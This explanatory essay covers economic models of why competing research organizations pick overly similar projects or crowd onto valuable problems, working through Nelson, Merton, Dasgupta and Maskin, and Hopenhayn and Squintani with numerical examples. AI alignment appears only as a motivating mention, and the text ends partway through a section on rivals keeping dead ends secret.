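# Why competing research organizations choose similar projects: economic models, evidence, and the case of AI alignment

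## What it means for research projects to be too similar

When several organizations work on the same problem and each chooses its own method, they may try many different methods, or most of them may settle on one or two. Economists have asked since the 1950s how much variety such a group should have, and they later asked whether competition produces it. Both questions apply to drug companies, university laboratories, and organizations doing AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

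In this section, the *problem* is what the organizations want to solve, an *approach* is one way of trying to solve it, and the *research portfolio* is all the projects they are pursuing at one time. If a portfolio has two projects, each with an even chance of success, and their outcomes are independent, both fail with probability 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), so at least one succeeds with probability 0.75. If both projects instead rest on the same assumption, and work only if it is true, they succeed or fail together, and the probability of a solution drops to 0.5. The expected number of successes is one in either case, but the similar projects succeed only when both do, and the second success adds little value.

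The *correlation* between two projects measures how much they tend to succeed or fail together, and it runs from −1 to 1. In this example, the chance of at least one success is 0.75 − 0.25r, where r is the correlation. At r = −1 the chance is 1, because exactly one of the two approaches must be right and somebody is trying each.

Making projects more different can lower the chance that any of them succeeds, because approaches that few teams choose are often less likely to work. Suppose the first team has a 50 percent chance of success, and a second team repeating its approach would have the same chance. The correlation between their outcomes is 0.6 rather than 1, because the teams differ in skill and luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 60 percent. If the second team instead took an independent approach with a 30 percent chance of success, the combined chance would be 65 percent,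 even though the second team would be more likely to fail. If the independent approach had only a 10 percent chance, the combined chance would be 55 percent, so repeating the first team's approach would be better.

"Too similar" needs a benchmark. The usual one is the *social optimum*, the allocation chosen by a planner who cares whether a problem is solved but not who solves it. Projects are *excessively correlated* if they are more correlated than they would be in the portfolio that, with the same number of organizations, has the greatest total expected benefit.

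Most real organizations choose projects without a planner. Economists predict their choices by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no organization could gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can fall short of the social optimum when there is an *externality*, an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser does not take into account. If one of the two teams that share an approach completely moves to an independent approach that is just as promising, its own chance of success stays at 0.5, but the public's chance of getting a solution rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The team's incentive to move depends on how much of that gain it receives.

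### Why parallel attempts need not be waste

Putting two teams on one problem is not always wasteful, even though the public needs only one solution. An early analysis from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development (Nelson, 1959, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*). The case for them was clearest when the technical advance was large, when nobody knew which alternative was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

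*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells Nelson's 1961 example of developing a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It turns out well with probability 0.4, and finishing the aircraft then takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it turns out badly, and finishing takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes, then completes a good one if any turned out well.

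With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both turn out badly is 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype therefore saves $2 million, after covering its own cost, and seven months. Nelson also assumed that each month of delay costs the equivalent of $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number.

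| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The last row adds an option that Scherer criticized Nelson for leaving out, which is to build one prototype, look at the result, and start another only if the first disappoints. This plan is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest. On these numbers, it beats building two prototypes in parallel only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars, so the case for parallel work is strongest for urgent problems.

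The table also assumes that how well one prototype turns out is independent of how well the others do. If two designs were so similar that they always turned out equally well, building the second would raise the total cost by $10 million, to $100 million, and development would still take 58 months. Nelson's argument therefore supports parallel projects only if they differ.

Governments have sometimes deliberately funded several approaches to the same problem. Scherer recalls that US officials initially backed five methods of producing material for the atomic bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million, and carried four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but officials canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

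Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, followed the same logic. Perna (2021), the program's chief operating officer, writes in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* that the plan was to support two vaccine candidates on each of four technologies, as insurance against failures of safety, efficacy, manufacturing or schedule. The program ended up supporting six. By the end of January 2021, five of them had entered the last phase of trials and two had emergency authorization, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The plan called for different technologies and deliberate duplication within each, because one company can fail to produce a vaccine even with a sound technology.

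### Repeated discoveries

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *multiples* for similar discoveries by scientists working independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that such duplication can be useful, and he criticized the belief that it proves too many people were doing the same thing, which he called the fallacy of wasteful duplication. Historians seldom see the scientists who tried and failed to make a discovery, so nobody knows how many attempts it took to make a solution likely. A funder who cuts the attempts down to one may lose the solution. A repeated discovery also confirms the original, and it gives a finding that went unnoticed another chance to be noticed.

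Merton proposed that there is a best amount of duplication, at which the chance of a solution is so close to its maximum that one more attempt would hardly raise it. He admitted that he could not say how to calculate that amount.

The two-project example shows why multiples are poor evidence that projects are too similar. Even when the projects are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of success, both succeed a quarter of the time and at least one succeeds three quarters of the time, so a third of solved problems are solved twice. If each project has a 90 percent chance, the share rises to nine in eleven. A high rate of multiples may only mean that the problems were easy. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) states explicitly that multiples are not evidence of too much correlation, even though competition does produce too much correlation in its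 model.

It is also not especially common for separate teams to make the same discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count such cases, since lists of famous examples cannot show how often they happen. In a 1966 survey of academic scientists, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of roughly 2.5 percent over a project's life. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, 2.9 percent of proteins involved more than one independent team. The figure for US patents was about 0.02 percent. But these are averages over all projects, most of them minor, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big.

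*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) also finds that multiples bunch together. Among 12,564 influential papers, the number of discoverers per discovery has a long tail of large groups. If multiples arose by independent chance at a uniform rate, that number would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. The paper defines a multiple loosely, counting two papers if both displaced the same earlier work in later citations, but Merton's own 264 cases and 1,434 collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton show the same pattern. We would expect a long tail if researchers crowd onto a few famous problems, but also if some problems were simply readier to be solved than others.

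### Similar approaches and crowded problems

Research projects can be too similar in two ways that are easy to confuse. Teams working on the same problem may take approaches that are too alike, which is *correlation*, or too many teams may work on one problem while others are neglected, which is *crowding*. Ten teams trying ten unrelated treatments for the same disease have low correlation but may still be crowded. If the ten teams were instead split evenly across five diseases, and the two teams on each disease used the same method, the crowding might be gone, but the correlation within each disease would be as high as possible.

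Crowding can do harm even when every approach is independent. If each team has an even chance, the first team on a problem adds 0.5 to the probability of a solution, the second adds 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. On an untouched problem of the same difficulty the fourth team would add 0.5, eight times as much. A planner would therefore move it as soon as the neglected problem was worth more than an eighth of the popular one. (Crowding also has a narrower form, too many researchers on one approach, and there it overlaps with correlation.)

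### Four explanations for the same picture

Suppose that ten laboratories are looking for a treatment and nine of them pursue the same approach. This split alone does not show how they came to choose their approaches.

Laboratories may choose projects that are too similar because they can gain more from duplicating work than the public does. A second copy of a solution adds little for the public, but a laboratory that ties with a rival may still collect a good part of the prize.

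The laboratories may also be learning from one another. Each has some evidence that the others lack, such as unpublished pilot results, which economists call a *private signal*. A laboratory that sees five others choose an approach can reasonably guess that their signals favored it. In an *informational cascade*, it becomes rational for a laboratory to act on others' choices regardless of its own signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys these cascades at length.

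Directors may also choose similar projects to protect their reputations, even when they learn nothing from each other's choices. This is called *reputational herding*. If funders take an unusual choice as a sign of low ability, a director may prefer a project that others have also chosen, so as not to fail alone.

The most ordinary explanation for all ten laboratories choosing the same approach is that they read the same journals, and the published evidence favors that approach. Merton thought that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, arise because scientists respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. We can call this *common-evidence convergence*, meaning that laboratories make similar choices without copying each other. Anyone who claims that laboratories are herding has to show that herding explains the similarity better.

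*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) distinguishes intentional herding from spurious herding. An investor herds intentionally if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but changes her mind when she learns that they stayed out (or the reverse). Herding is spurious when investors react alike to the same public news, as when many sell shares because a rise in interest rates has made shares less attractive. Learning from others' choices and protecting a reputation both lead to intentional herding, while common evidence leads to spurious herding.

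The distinction needs some care when applied to research instead of finance. Distorted rewards fit neither category well, because laboratories that choose at the same moment and in secret cannot be copying, yet their choices may still be too alike. Bikhchandani and Sharma set aside the direct effects of one investor's choice on another's payoff as unimportant in most financial markets, but these effects are central to a research race. They also call spurious herding efficient, which it need not be in research. Suppose everyone agrees that approach A has a 50 percent chance of success and approach B, which is independent of A, has a 40 percent chance. Two laboratories that each follow the evidence both choose A. If their projects succeed or fail together, the chance of a solution is 50 percent, whereas one laboratory on each approach would have made it 70 percent. The projects are therefore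 too similar, even though the evidence was right and neither laboratory copied the other.

It is hard for an outsider to tell these explanations apart, because they would have to know what each laboratory would have done had it not known about the others. Bikhchandani and Sharma think that a researcher can sometimes control for public information statistically and check whether any similarity remains. That similarity could still come from cascades, concern for reputation or pay schemes, and separating those would require data on what the decision-makers privately expected, which hardly anyone has.

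Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent relative to their prewar share. The titles of scientific papers on the two sides grew steadily less alike until the fighting ended. Contact evidently makes research more similar, but scientists lost access to both the enemy's results and its choice of topics, so the divergence is equally consistent with their having previously responded to the same evidence or copied each other's topics.

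## Why rivals for one prize choose approaches that are too alike

Dasgupta and Maskin modeled two firms racing to make one innovation and concluded that the firms' projects would be too highly correlated. Neither firm can copy or learn from the other, so any excess similarity must come from the payoffs of the race.

### A line of projects

Each firm in the model picks one project from a line that runs from 0 to 1. The closer together two projects lie, the more correlated they are. The most ordinary project, at the midpoint, is the cheapest. Costs rise ever faster toward the ends, on the assumption that an unusual strategy takes more materials and other inputs. One firm picks from the left half and the other from the right, so each decides only how far from the middle to go.

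Every project yields a result of uncertain quality, and the public benefits only from the better of the two firms' results, just as a manufacturer needs only the best process. The firm with the better result collects its full value, and the other firm collects nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin call this winner-takes-all rule an idealization. Patents come close to it, and even without a patent, the first firm to develop a product often takes a large share of the profits.

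They prove in Proposition 2 that competing firms choose more similar projects than a planner would choose for them. Suppose one firm's result is worth $100 million and its rival's is worth $90 million. The winner collects $100 million, but the public would have had the $90 million result anyway, so the winner added only $10 million. The rule overpays every winner by the value of the result it beat. The overpayment is large when a firm narrowly beats a good result, which happens more often when the two projects are alike. Each firm therefore has a reason to stay near its rival that a planner would not share.

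Dasgupta and Maskin describe the same problem as an externality. A firm that chooses an approach less like its rival's makes it more likely that the rival will succeed when the firm fails. The public gains from this, but the firm earns nothing from its rival's success.

The proof assumes that as two projects become more similar, equal results gain the most in probability and very unequal results the least, and that good results are as likely as correspondingly bad ones. Proposition 3 covers a simpler case, in which a project either succeeds or fails. All projects now cost the same, but unusual ones succeed less often, and a firm earns more if it succeeds alone than if its rival succeeds too. The firms again choose projects that are too highly correlated.

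Suppose a project at the midpoint succeeds half the time, and that this chance falls with the square of the distance from the midpoint, to 30 percent at either end. If two firms split the prize equally when both succeed, they choose projects with a correlation of about 0.79, and at least one firm succeeds 54.3 percent of the time. A planner would spread the projects out until the correlation was about 0.43, which raises the chance of at least one success to 57.5 percent.

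### Two firms and two approaches

The mechanism is easier to follow with only two approaches. Approach A succeeds with probability 0.5, and approach B independently succeeds with probability 0.3. Two firms on the same approach succeed or fail together, and if both succeed they split the prize. Research costs nothing, and the prize is 1.

If a rival chooses A, a firm that also chooses A has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the firm chooses B instead, it wins alone with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and ties with probability 0.15, so its expected payoff is 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225. The table gives a firm's expected payoff for each combination.

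| | Rival chooses A | Rival chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses A | 0.250 | 0.425 |
| Firm chooses B | 0.225 | 0.150 |

Approach A gives each firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both choose it, and the chance of a solution is 0.5. With one firm on each approach, it would be 0.65. If one firm moved from A to B, it would bear the whole loss, 0.025, and its rival would get the whole gain, 0.175, as the rival's payoff rose from 0.25 to 0.425. The difference, 0.15, is the increase in the public's chance of getting a solution.

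A single owner of both laboratories would avoid this mistake, because it would compare 0.65 with 0.5 and put one laboratory on each approach. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, show that when research can only succeed or fail, a monopolist divides a given research budget among projects exactly as a planner would, though it may set the budget too low. So the duplication arises because the two laboratories are rivals, and the desire for profit would not produce it by itself.

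The example generalizes easily. Write p for A's chance of success and q for B's, with q smaller than p. With a rival on A, joining it pays p/2, and choosing B pays q(1 − p/2), because the firm gives up half the prize whenever the rival also succeeds. Both firms choose A when

q < p / (2 − p).

If p is 0.5, the second firm will choose B only if B's chance of success is above one in three. A planner would put that firm on B however small the chance, because a second firm on A adds nothing. Competition still gives firms some reason to differ. If B had a 40 percent chance of success, the second firm could expect 0.30 of the prize from B and 0.25 from joining A, so the firms would choose different approaches without a planner.

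The better the leading approach, the closer the alternative must come to it, proportionally, for a rival to choose it. When A has a 10 percent chance, B needs only a little over 5 percent, but when A has a 90 percent chance, B needs almost 82 percent. The public still loses little when A is nearly sure to work, because B matters only if A fails. The loss is q(1 − p), which cannot exceed about 17 percentage points in this setup. It approaches that limit when A's chance is about 59 percent and B's is about 41 percent.

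If the correlation between two projects on A is only 0.6, as in the earlier example of two teams, a firm that joins a rival on A has an expected payoff of 0.30. This makes A more attractive to firms than before, but sending the second firm to B instead of A would raise the chance of a solution by only 5 points. A planner would send the second firm to B if B's chance of success exceeded 20 percent, while the firm would choose B only if that chance exceeded 40 percent.

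At the other extreme, exactly one approach can work and nobody knows which. Dasgupta and Maskin note that this sometimes happens in basic research and makes projects negatively correlated. Suppose that A is the right approach with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.25 each. If two firms both choose A, each has a 0.25 chance of winning the prize, and neither can improve its chance by switching to B or C. The chance that at least one firm finds the solution is 0.5, but it would be 0.75 if one of them switched.

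*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima 2026) gives a bound on how much rivals' overlapping choices can reduce the chance that any of them finds the prize. If N searchers split the prize equally whenever several of them find it, the best possible chance is at most 2 − 1/N times the chance in equilibrium. Two firms can therefore lose up to a third of the best possible chance, and a large group can lose almost half. In one example from the paper, eight searchers look for a prize hidden in one of sixteen boxes. They pool some unreliable clues, and each then picks a box by the same random rule. On average they open fewer than three different boxes, and they find the prize 60 percent of the time. A coordinator who sent them to the eight likeliest boxes would find it 86 percent of the time.

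### How much a tied winner keeps

The equal split is only one way to pay firms that both succeed. Let s be the *tied-winner share*, the fraction of the full prize that a firm keeps when its rival succeeds too. A firm's expected payoff is then

(its own chance of success) − (1 − s) × (the chance that both succeed).

The public's chance of a solution is the sum of the two firms' chances of success minus the *overlap*, which is the chance that both succeed. A planner subtracts the whole overlap, but a firm subtracts only the fraction 1 − s of it.

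A firm that moves away from its rival's approach lowers its own chance of success but also reduces the overlap. The planner wants the move if the overlap falls by more than the firm's chance of success. The firm wants it only if (1 − s) times the fall in overlap is greater than its loss, so with an equal split the overlap has to fall by more than twice as much as the firm's chance of success. In the example, moving from A to B lowers the firm's chance of success by 0.2 and the overlap by 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.15. The planner wants the move because 0.35 is greater than 0.2, but the firm stays with A because half of 0.35 is only 0.175.

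| Tied-winner share | Payoff from joining the rival on A | Payoff from choosing B | Equilibrium | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.150 | one firm on each | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.188 | one firm on each | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.225 | both on A | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.263 | both on A | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | both on A | 0.50 |

Both firms choose A when s exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, which is B's odds of success (3 to 7) divided by A's (1 to 1). In general, both choose A when s exceeds B's odds divided by A's. If s is 1, any advantage of A over B is enough to attract both firms, and if s is 0, no advantage is enough.

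A tied-winner share of zero describes a market in which successful firms compete fiercely on price. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied such a market in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*. A firm that innovates alone earns a profit, but if two firms innovate, they undercut each other until neither does, and consumers get the whole benefit. An additional project therefore earns a profit only if every other project fails, which is also the only case in which it benefits the public. Sah and Stiglitz found that the projects firms choose in such a market maximize the chance of success for the money spent, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. The firms still spend too little in total, because a lone innovator's profit is usually smaller than what consumers would gain.

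In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the number of firms also has no effect on the market's portfolio. Farrell and colleagues show that this result does not hold under Cournot competition, a less intense kind in which firms choose how much to produce and two successful innovators both earn some profit.

Softer competition should therefore lead to more duplication, and it does in the model in Letina's *The road not taken* (2016). Many approaches are equally promising, but they differ in cost and only one will turn out to work. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 million prize and there are ten approaches. An approach that the rival doesn't fund is worth $10 million to a firm. If tied winners each keep 40 percent of the prize, an approach that the rival also funds is worth $4 million. Both firms will then fund every approach that costs less than $4 million, only one will fund each approach that costs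 between $4 million and $10 million, and neither will fund anything more expensive. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) finds the same pattern in every equilibrium of a similar two-firm model. If price competition reduced each tied winner's share to 10 percent, the firms would duplicate only the approaches that cost less than $1 million. Letina's general result is that fiercer competition reduces duplication and increases the variety of approaches.

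So the duplication comes from paying too much for a second success. A second firm on A adds nothing to the chance of a solution but still expects 0.25, all of it taken from the first firm. The total payment need not be too high for this to happen. When tied winners split the prize equally, the firms together receive exactly the value of the solution. A smaller prize would not help either. Halving it would halve every payoff in the table and leave the firms' choices the same.

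### When variety costs nothing

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986) also compares the choices of winner-takes-all competitors with the social optimum, but reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It finds that neither firms nor society has any preference for correlation as such, though they may differ over how much risk to take, depending on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is and how risk-averse they are. In the 1984 working paper of the same title, firms choose how heavily to rely on different "knowledge bases", and the mix determines both how risky their strategies are and how closely those strategies are correlated.

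The two results are consistent once we account for what a firm gives up by choosing a different project. Suppose that B is just as promising as A, with a 50 percent chance of success. With a rival on A and an equal split, joining it still pays 0.25, but choosing B now pays 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The firm chooses B out of self-interest, because it would rather win alone than share, and the planner also wants it to choose B. Citing Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, Dasgupta and Maskin note that if moving apart only lowered the correlation, both the market and the planner would put the two firms at opposite ends of the line. Dasgupta and Maskin made unusual projects more expensive to create a trade-off.

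In the algebra behind Proposition 3, the public's gain from firms moving slightly further apart than in their equilibrium is proportional to s/(1 − s) times the rate at which distance lowers a firm's chance of success. Here s is the tied-winner share. The gain is zero unless tied winners keep some of the prize and distance lowers the chance of success, so competition makes projects too similar only when both are true.

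How often an unusual approach costs more is an empirical question, and Dasgupta and Maskin offer only an intuition about it. An unusual approach probably often needs tools and skills that are harder to find. But researchers may also have neglected an approach by accident, and then it could cost no more than the popular one and be just as promising. In that case, Dasgupta and Maskin's model gives no reason to expect too much similarity.

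Cardon and Sasaki (1998), in *Preemptive Search and R&D Clustering*, found that firms may all try to develop the same technology even when the alternatives are equally promising, only one firm can patent each technology, and no firm learns from another. Choi and Gerlach (2011), in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, explain why. If two firms develop different technologies and both succeed, they sell competing products. If they race for the same technology, only one gets the patent, and it has a monopoly at least until the loser develops the other.

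This motive can be strong. Suppose each technology independently works with probability 0.8, and two firms selling competing products each earn a tenth of the monopoly profit. If both firms choose the same technology, they succeed or fail together and are equally likely to get the patent, so each expects 0.4 of the monopoly profit. If they choose different technologies, each has a monopoly with probability 0.16 and competes with the other with probability 0.64, for an expected 0.224. Both firms expect to earn more by choosing the same technology, although choosing different ones would raise the chance that at least one works from 80 to 96 percent. In this example, a firm's expected profit when both succeed depends on whether they used the same technology, which Dasgupta and Maskin's model does not allow.

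In Choi and Gerlach's model, a product needs two innovations, each with its own patent. In their simplest example, the first innovation is sure to work and the second works half the time. Two firms have two periods, and each can try one innovation per period. If they divide the work at the start, they complete the product with probability 7/8. In equilibrium, both start with the easy innovation, and the probability falls to 3/4. If one firm starts with the easy innovation, the other expects 12/32 of the product's value from doing the same and 11/32 from starting with the hard one. The easy patent is valuable because nobody can sell the product without it, so its owner can demand half the profit from whoever achieves the hard innovation.

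### What the result depends on

Dasgupta and Maskin simplified their model heavily to isolate the effect of the reward. They kept the number of firms fixed, assumed somebody could monitor the firms' efforts, and let the winner collect the full public value of its result. They also chose cost functions that rule out multiple local optima. Without that last assumption, their results show only that moving the projects slightly further apart would be an improvement, and the best portfolio could look quite different.

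The assumption that each firm runs only one project matters more than these. Sah and Stiglitz criticized earlier models of research for assuming this, because a real firm can pursue several projects at once. In the example with A and B, suppose both firms are working on A. If one of them could add B as a second project, it would gain 0.15, the probability that B succeeds and A fails. The public would gain the same amount, so the firm would add B whenever the gain was worth the cost. The model therefore fits small organizations with one line of work better than large companies with many.

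The model also assumes that a second success has no value for the public. Dasgupta and Maskin set aside the value of independently confirming a discovery as a separate matter. Letina notes that a second success can also benefit the public because two firms with the same innovation compete and charge less for it. If a second success is worth a fraction v of the first, a planner should subtract only 1 − v of the overlap. Projects then tend to be too similar if s is greater than v, and too different if s is smaller than v. With an equal split, the bias disappears only if a second success is worth half as much as the first.

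The authors wrote that they had no settled beliefs in advance about which way the market would be biased, and they called their answer a "tentative conclusion". They also found that competition leads firms to spend too much on each project and, in many cases, to take too much risk, at least when the outcomes are independent. They left open whether competing firms invest too much in research overall. They were bolder about their own profession, where they thought the most important moral was that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" This claim relies on an analogy between patents and priority in science, but scientists who make the same discovery need not divide the credit as firms divide a market.

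### Paying for unique contribution

If overpaying for duplicates causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to pay each firm only for what it adds. When results differ in quality, the winner would receive the difference in value between its result and the runner-up's, which is $10 million in the earlier example instead of $100 million. A firm would then gain from making its approach less like its rival's exactly when the public would gain too.

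When research can only succeed or fail, this means setting the tied-winner share to zero. Under this rule, which Nakajima calls the *sole-rescue rule*, a searcher collects the prize only if nobody else found it. In the example, joining a rival on A would pay nothing, and choosing B would pay 0.15, the amount a firm on B adds to the chance of a solution. Nakajima proves that, in the search with boxes, every equilibrium in which the searchers do not randomize is then as good as a planner's assignment.

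That last condition matters because the firms still have to settle which of them takes B. If the two firms in the example cannot coordinate, each may choose at random, and in equilibrium each picks A with probability 0.7. The chance of a solution is then 54.5 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent they reach with an equal split but well below 65 percent. Publicly assigning roles, or letting one firm choose before the other, would solve this.

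The rule also pays neither firm when both succeed, which happens 15 percent of the time with one firm on A and one on B. This could discourage firms from entering, and it gives two successful firms a reason to hide one success and share the prize in private. A funder would also have to decide whether two solutions were the same. Nakajima acknowledges that difficulties with attribution, side payments, risk aversion and collusion may make a literal version of the rule impractical.

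A milder remedy is a bonus for success by a neglected route. In the example, one firm will move to B if the funder adds slightly more than a twelfth of the prize to any success through B. The bonus costs the funder about 2.5 percent of the prize on average and raises the chance of a solution from 50 to 65 percent. *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020) describes a similar case with two searchers and four locations. A 5 percent bonus for a find in one location makes it an equilibrium for the searchers to cover all four, at an expected cost of about 1 percent of the prize. To set such a bonus, the funder has to know which approach is neglected and by roughly how much. A buyer who does not know the best approach can sometimes rely more on the design of a contest. Letina and Schmutzler's *Inducing Variety* shows that a tournament can produce the socially optimal variety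 under some conditions if suppliers may submit only a low bid or a high bid, where the high bid amounts to a bonus.

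## Crowding on valuable problems, and models that find no bias or too much variety

In the models so far, every firm works on the same problem and chooses only its approach. Researchers also choose which problem to work on. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) concludes that competition leads to crowding, with too many researchers working on the problems with the highest returns.

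### Two researchers and two problems

The simplest version of the model has two researchers and two problems, with solutions worth, say, 100 and 60. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 0.5, and two working independently on the same problem solve it with probability 0.75. The first to solve it collects its full value, and each is equally likely to be first.

The expected value of the researchers' work is 75 if both choose the richer problem and 80 if they split up, so a planner would split them up. But a researcher whose rival is on the richer problem can expect 37.5 (half of 75) from joining the rival and only 30 from working on the poorer problem, so both choose the richer one.

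The second researcher on the richer problem raises its expected value by only 25, from 50 to 75, but expects to collect 37.5. The extra 12.5 comes from the first researcher, whose expected reward falls from 50 to 37.5. If the poorer problem were worth less than 50, a planner would also put both researchers on the richer one. If it were worth more than 75, the researchers would split up on their own. Competition gives a worse result than the planner's only between those two values, where both researchers choose the richer problem and a planner would split them up.

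### Many researchers

When there are many researchers, they keep joining the better problems until the expected reward per person is the same on every problem. A planner would instead compare what one more researcher would add to each problem. The model fixes the total number of researchers, so if some problems have too many, others must have too few.

Crowding is not always harmful in this model. Suppose that quadrupling the number of researchers on a problem always doubles the chance of solving it. Each researcher then expects to collect twice what they add. Because this is equally true of every problem, nobody has a reason to choose the wrong one, and the market's allocation is the best possible. This pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because the chance of success cannot exceed 1. On a crowded enough problem, another researcher adds almost nothing but still gets an equal share of the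 expected reward.

In the standard model of a patent race, each researcher has the same chance of making the discovery at every moment, independently of the others. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that the market then puts too many researchers on every problem above a certain value and too few on every problem below it. The number of researchers on a problem grows linearly with its value, whereas a planner would increase the number only with the square root of the value.

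To see how much this could matter, they assume that a few problems are worth far more than the rest. A planner could then get up to about 20 percent more value from the same researchers. In this worst case, their formulas imply that the planner would also assign people to problems worth less than a third as much as the least valuable one the market takes up. The market would overcrowd only problems worth more than about three times its least valuable one.

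Researchers choose problems for the expected return on their time, so the crowded problems need not be the most important ones. If all problems are equally valuable, too many people work on the easy ones. Hopenhayn and Squintani also cite a model by Lee in which too few researchers work on a valuable problem because it is difficult.

### Losses that build up over time

The larger losses occur when researchers move on to new problems. Changing problems usually takes extra work, such as learning new methods, and when somebody solves a problem, everybody working on it has to move. A researcher who joins a crowded problem makes it more likely that all the others will have to do this work soon, but doesn't take that into account.

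Suppose that moving to another problem costs each researcher 1, that new problems keep arriving, and that the least valuable problem anyone works on is worth 10. In equilibrium, a problem worth 30 attracts 20 researchers. When one of them solves it, all 20 have to move, at a total cost of 20, which leaves only 10 of the 30. The same happens with every problem, because researchers keep joining until the total cost of moving equals the problem's value above 10. The total value of research is then no higher than if every problem were worth only 10.

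Lowering the cost of moving would not help. If the cost fell to 0.5 per move, the crowd on the same problem would grow to 40, and the total cost of moving would still be 20.

The other loss is that researchers take up good problems too soon. Suppose there are two periods and two problems, worth 300 and 100. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. If there were only one period, a planner would be indifferent between splitting the researchers up and putting both on the richer problem, because the expected value is 150 either way. With two periods, splitting them up in the first is worth about 255, and putting both on the richer problem is worth 250. Splitting up is better because it makes the richer problem more likely to remain unsolved until the second period, when both researchers can work on it.

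A researcher who leaves the richer problem for later shares this benefit with her rival but bears the whole cost. If her rival is working on the richer problem, she can expect 125 over the two periods if she joins in, but only about 90 if she starts with the poorer one. With many researchers, her share of the benefit would be negligible. In the long run, competition therefore leaves fewer good problems open than a planner would. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that the loss would be smaller if solving good problems tended to lead to other good ones.

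They also made a rough calculation for this long-run case, using a distribution of values consistent with estimates for patents. With a moving cost of 1 million, the market achieves about 28 percent of the value that a planner would. As the cost approaches zero, the figure falls to about 17 percent, because a planner would spend almost nothing on moving while crowding in the market keeps growing. The planner gets 3.5 to 6 times as much value as the market, compared with at most 1.2 times when researchers cannot move. Because these results differ so much, the calculation is better evidence that the loss could be large than of how large it is. It also assumes that everybody knows what each problem is worth before starting on it.

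### Why patents do not help

In this model, crowding occurs even though innovators already receive all the value they create, so the usual argument for patents, that innovators would otherwise receive too little, doesn't apply. A patent covers only a solution, so nobody owns the open problem or can limit how many people work on it. If each problem had an owner who hired the researchers, the owner would take into account the cost of moving them and the value of leaving the problem for later, and the allocation would be optimal.

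A more practical remedy is to subsidize research with lower returns, as governments have done for drugs that treat rare diseases. Tax breaks that leave the choice of problem to firms do not correct the bias. Hopenhayn and Squintani suspect that some prizes and academic careers make it worse by encouraging people to compete for a few high-profile breakthroughs.

### When everybody should work on the same problem

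The crowding result depends on some waste when researchers work on the same problem or switch problems. Suppose instead that twice as many researchers solve a problem in half the time, and that switching wastes nothing. A planner would put everybody on the most valuable problem, then move them all to the next, and so on. Competing researchers would do the same, so there would be no bias.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, use a model of this kind, with free movement and no duplicated effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that their own crowding result may not arise under these assumptions. Bryan and Lemus find two other distortions. Firms race for easy but less valuable inventions, since they may lose them to a rival if they wait. Firms also work on difficult inventions if they can keep a larger share of the value. Firms can therefore choose projects that are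 too easy or too hard, depending on which effect is stronger.

To correct this, a policy would have to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only inventions that somebody made. In a version of the abstract posted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warn that such policies may even leave society worse off than having no policy.

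### Dead ends that rivals keep secret

Even when competitors should all work on the same thing, they may waste effort because they do not know what their rivals have learned. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modeled two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safer, less valuable one. Firms can see each other's successes, for example through patents, but not each other's failures or current projects.

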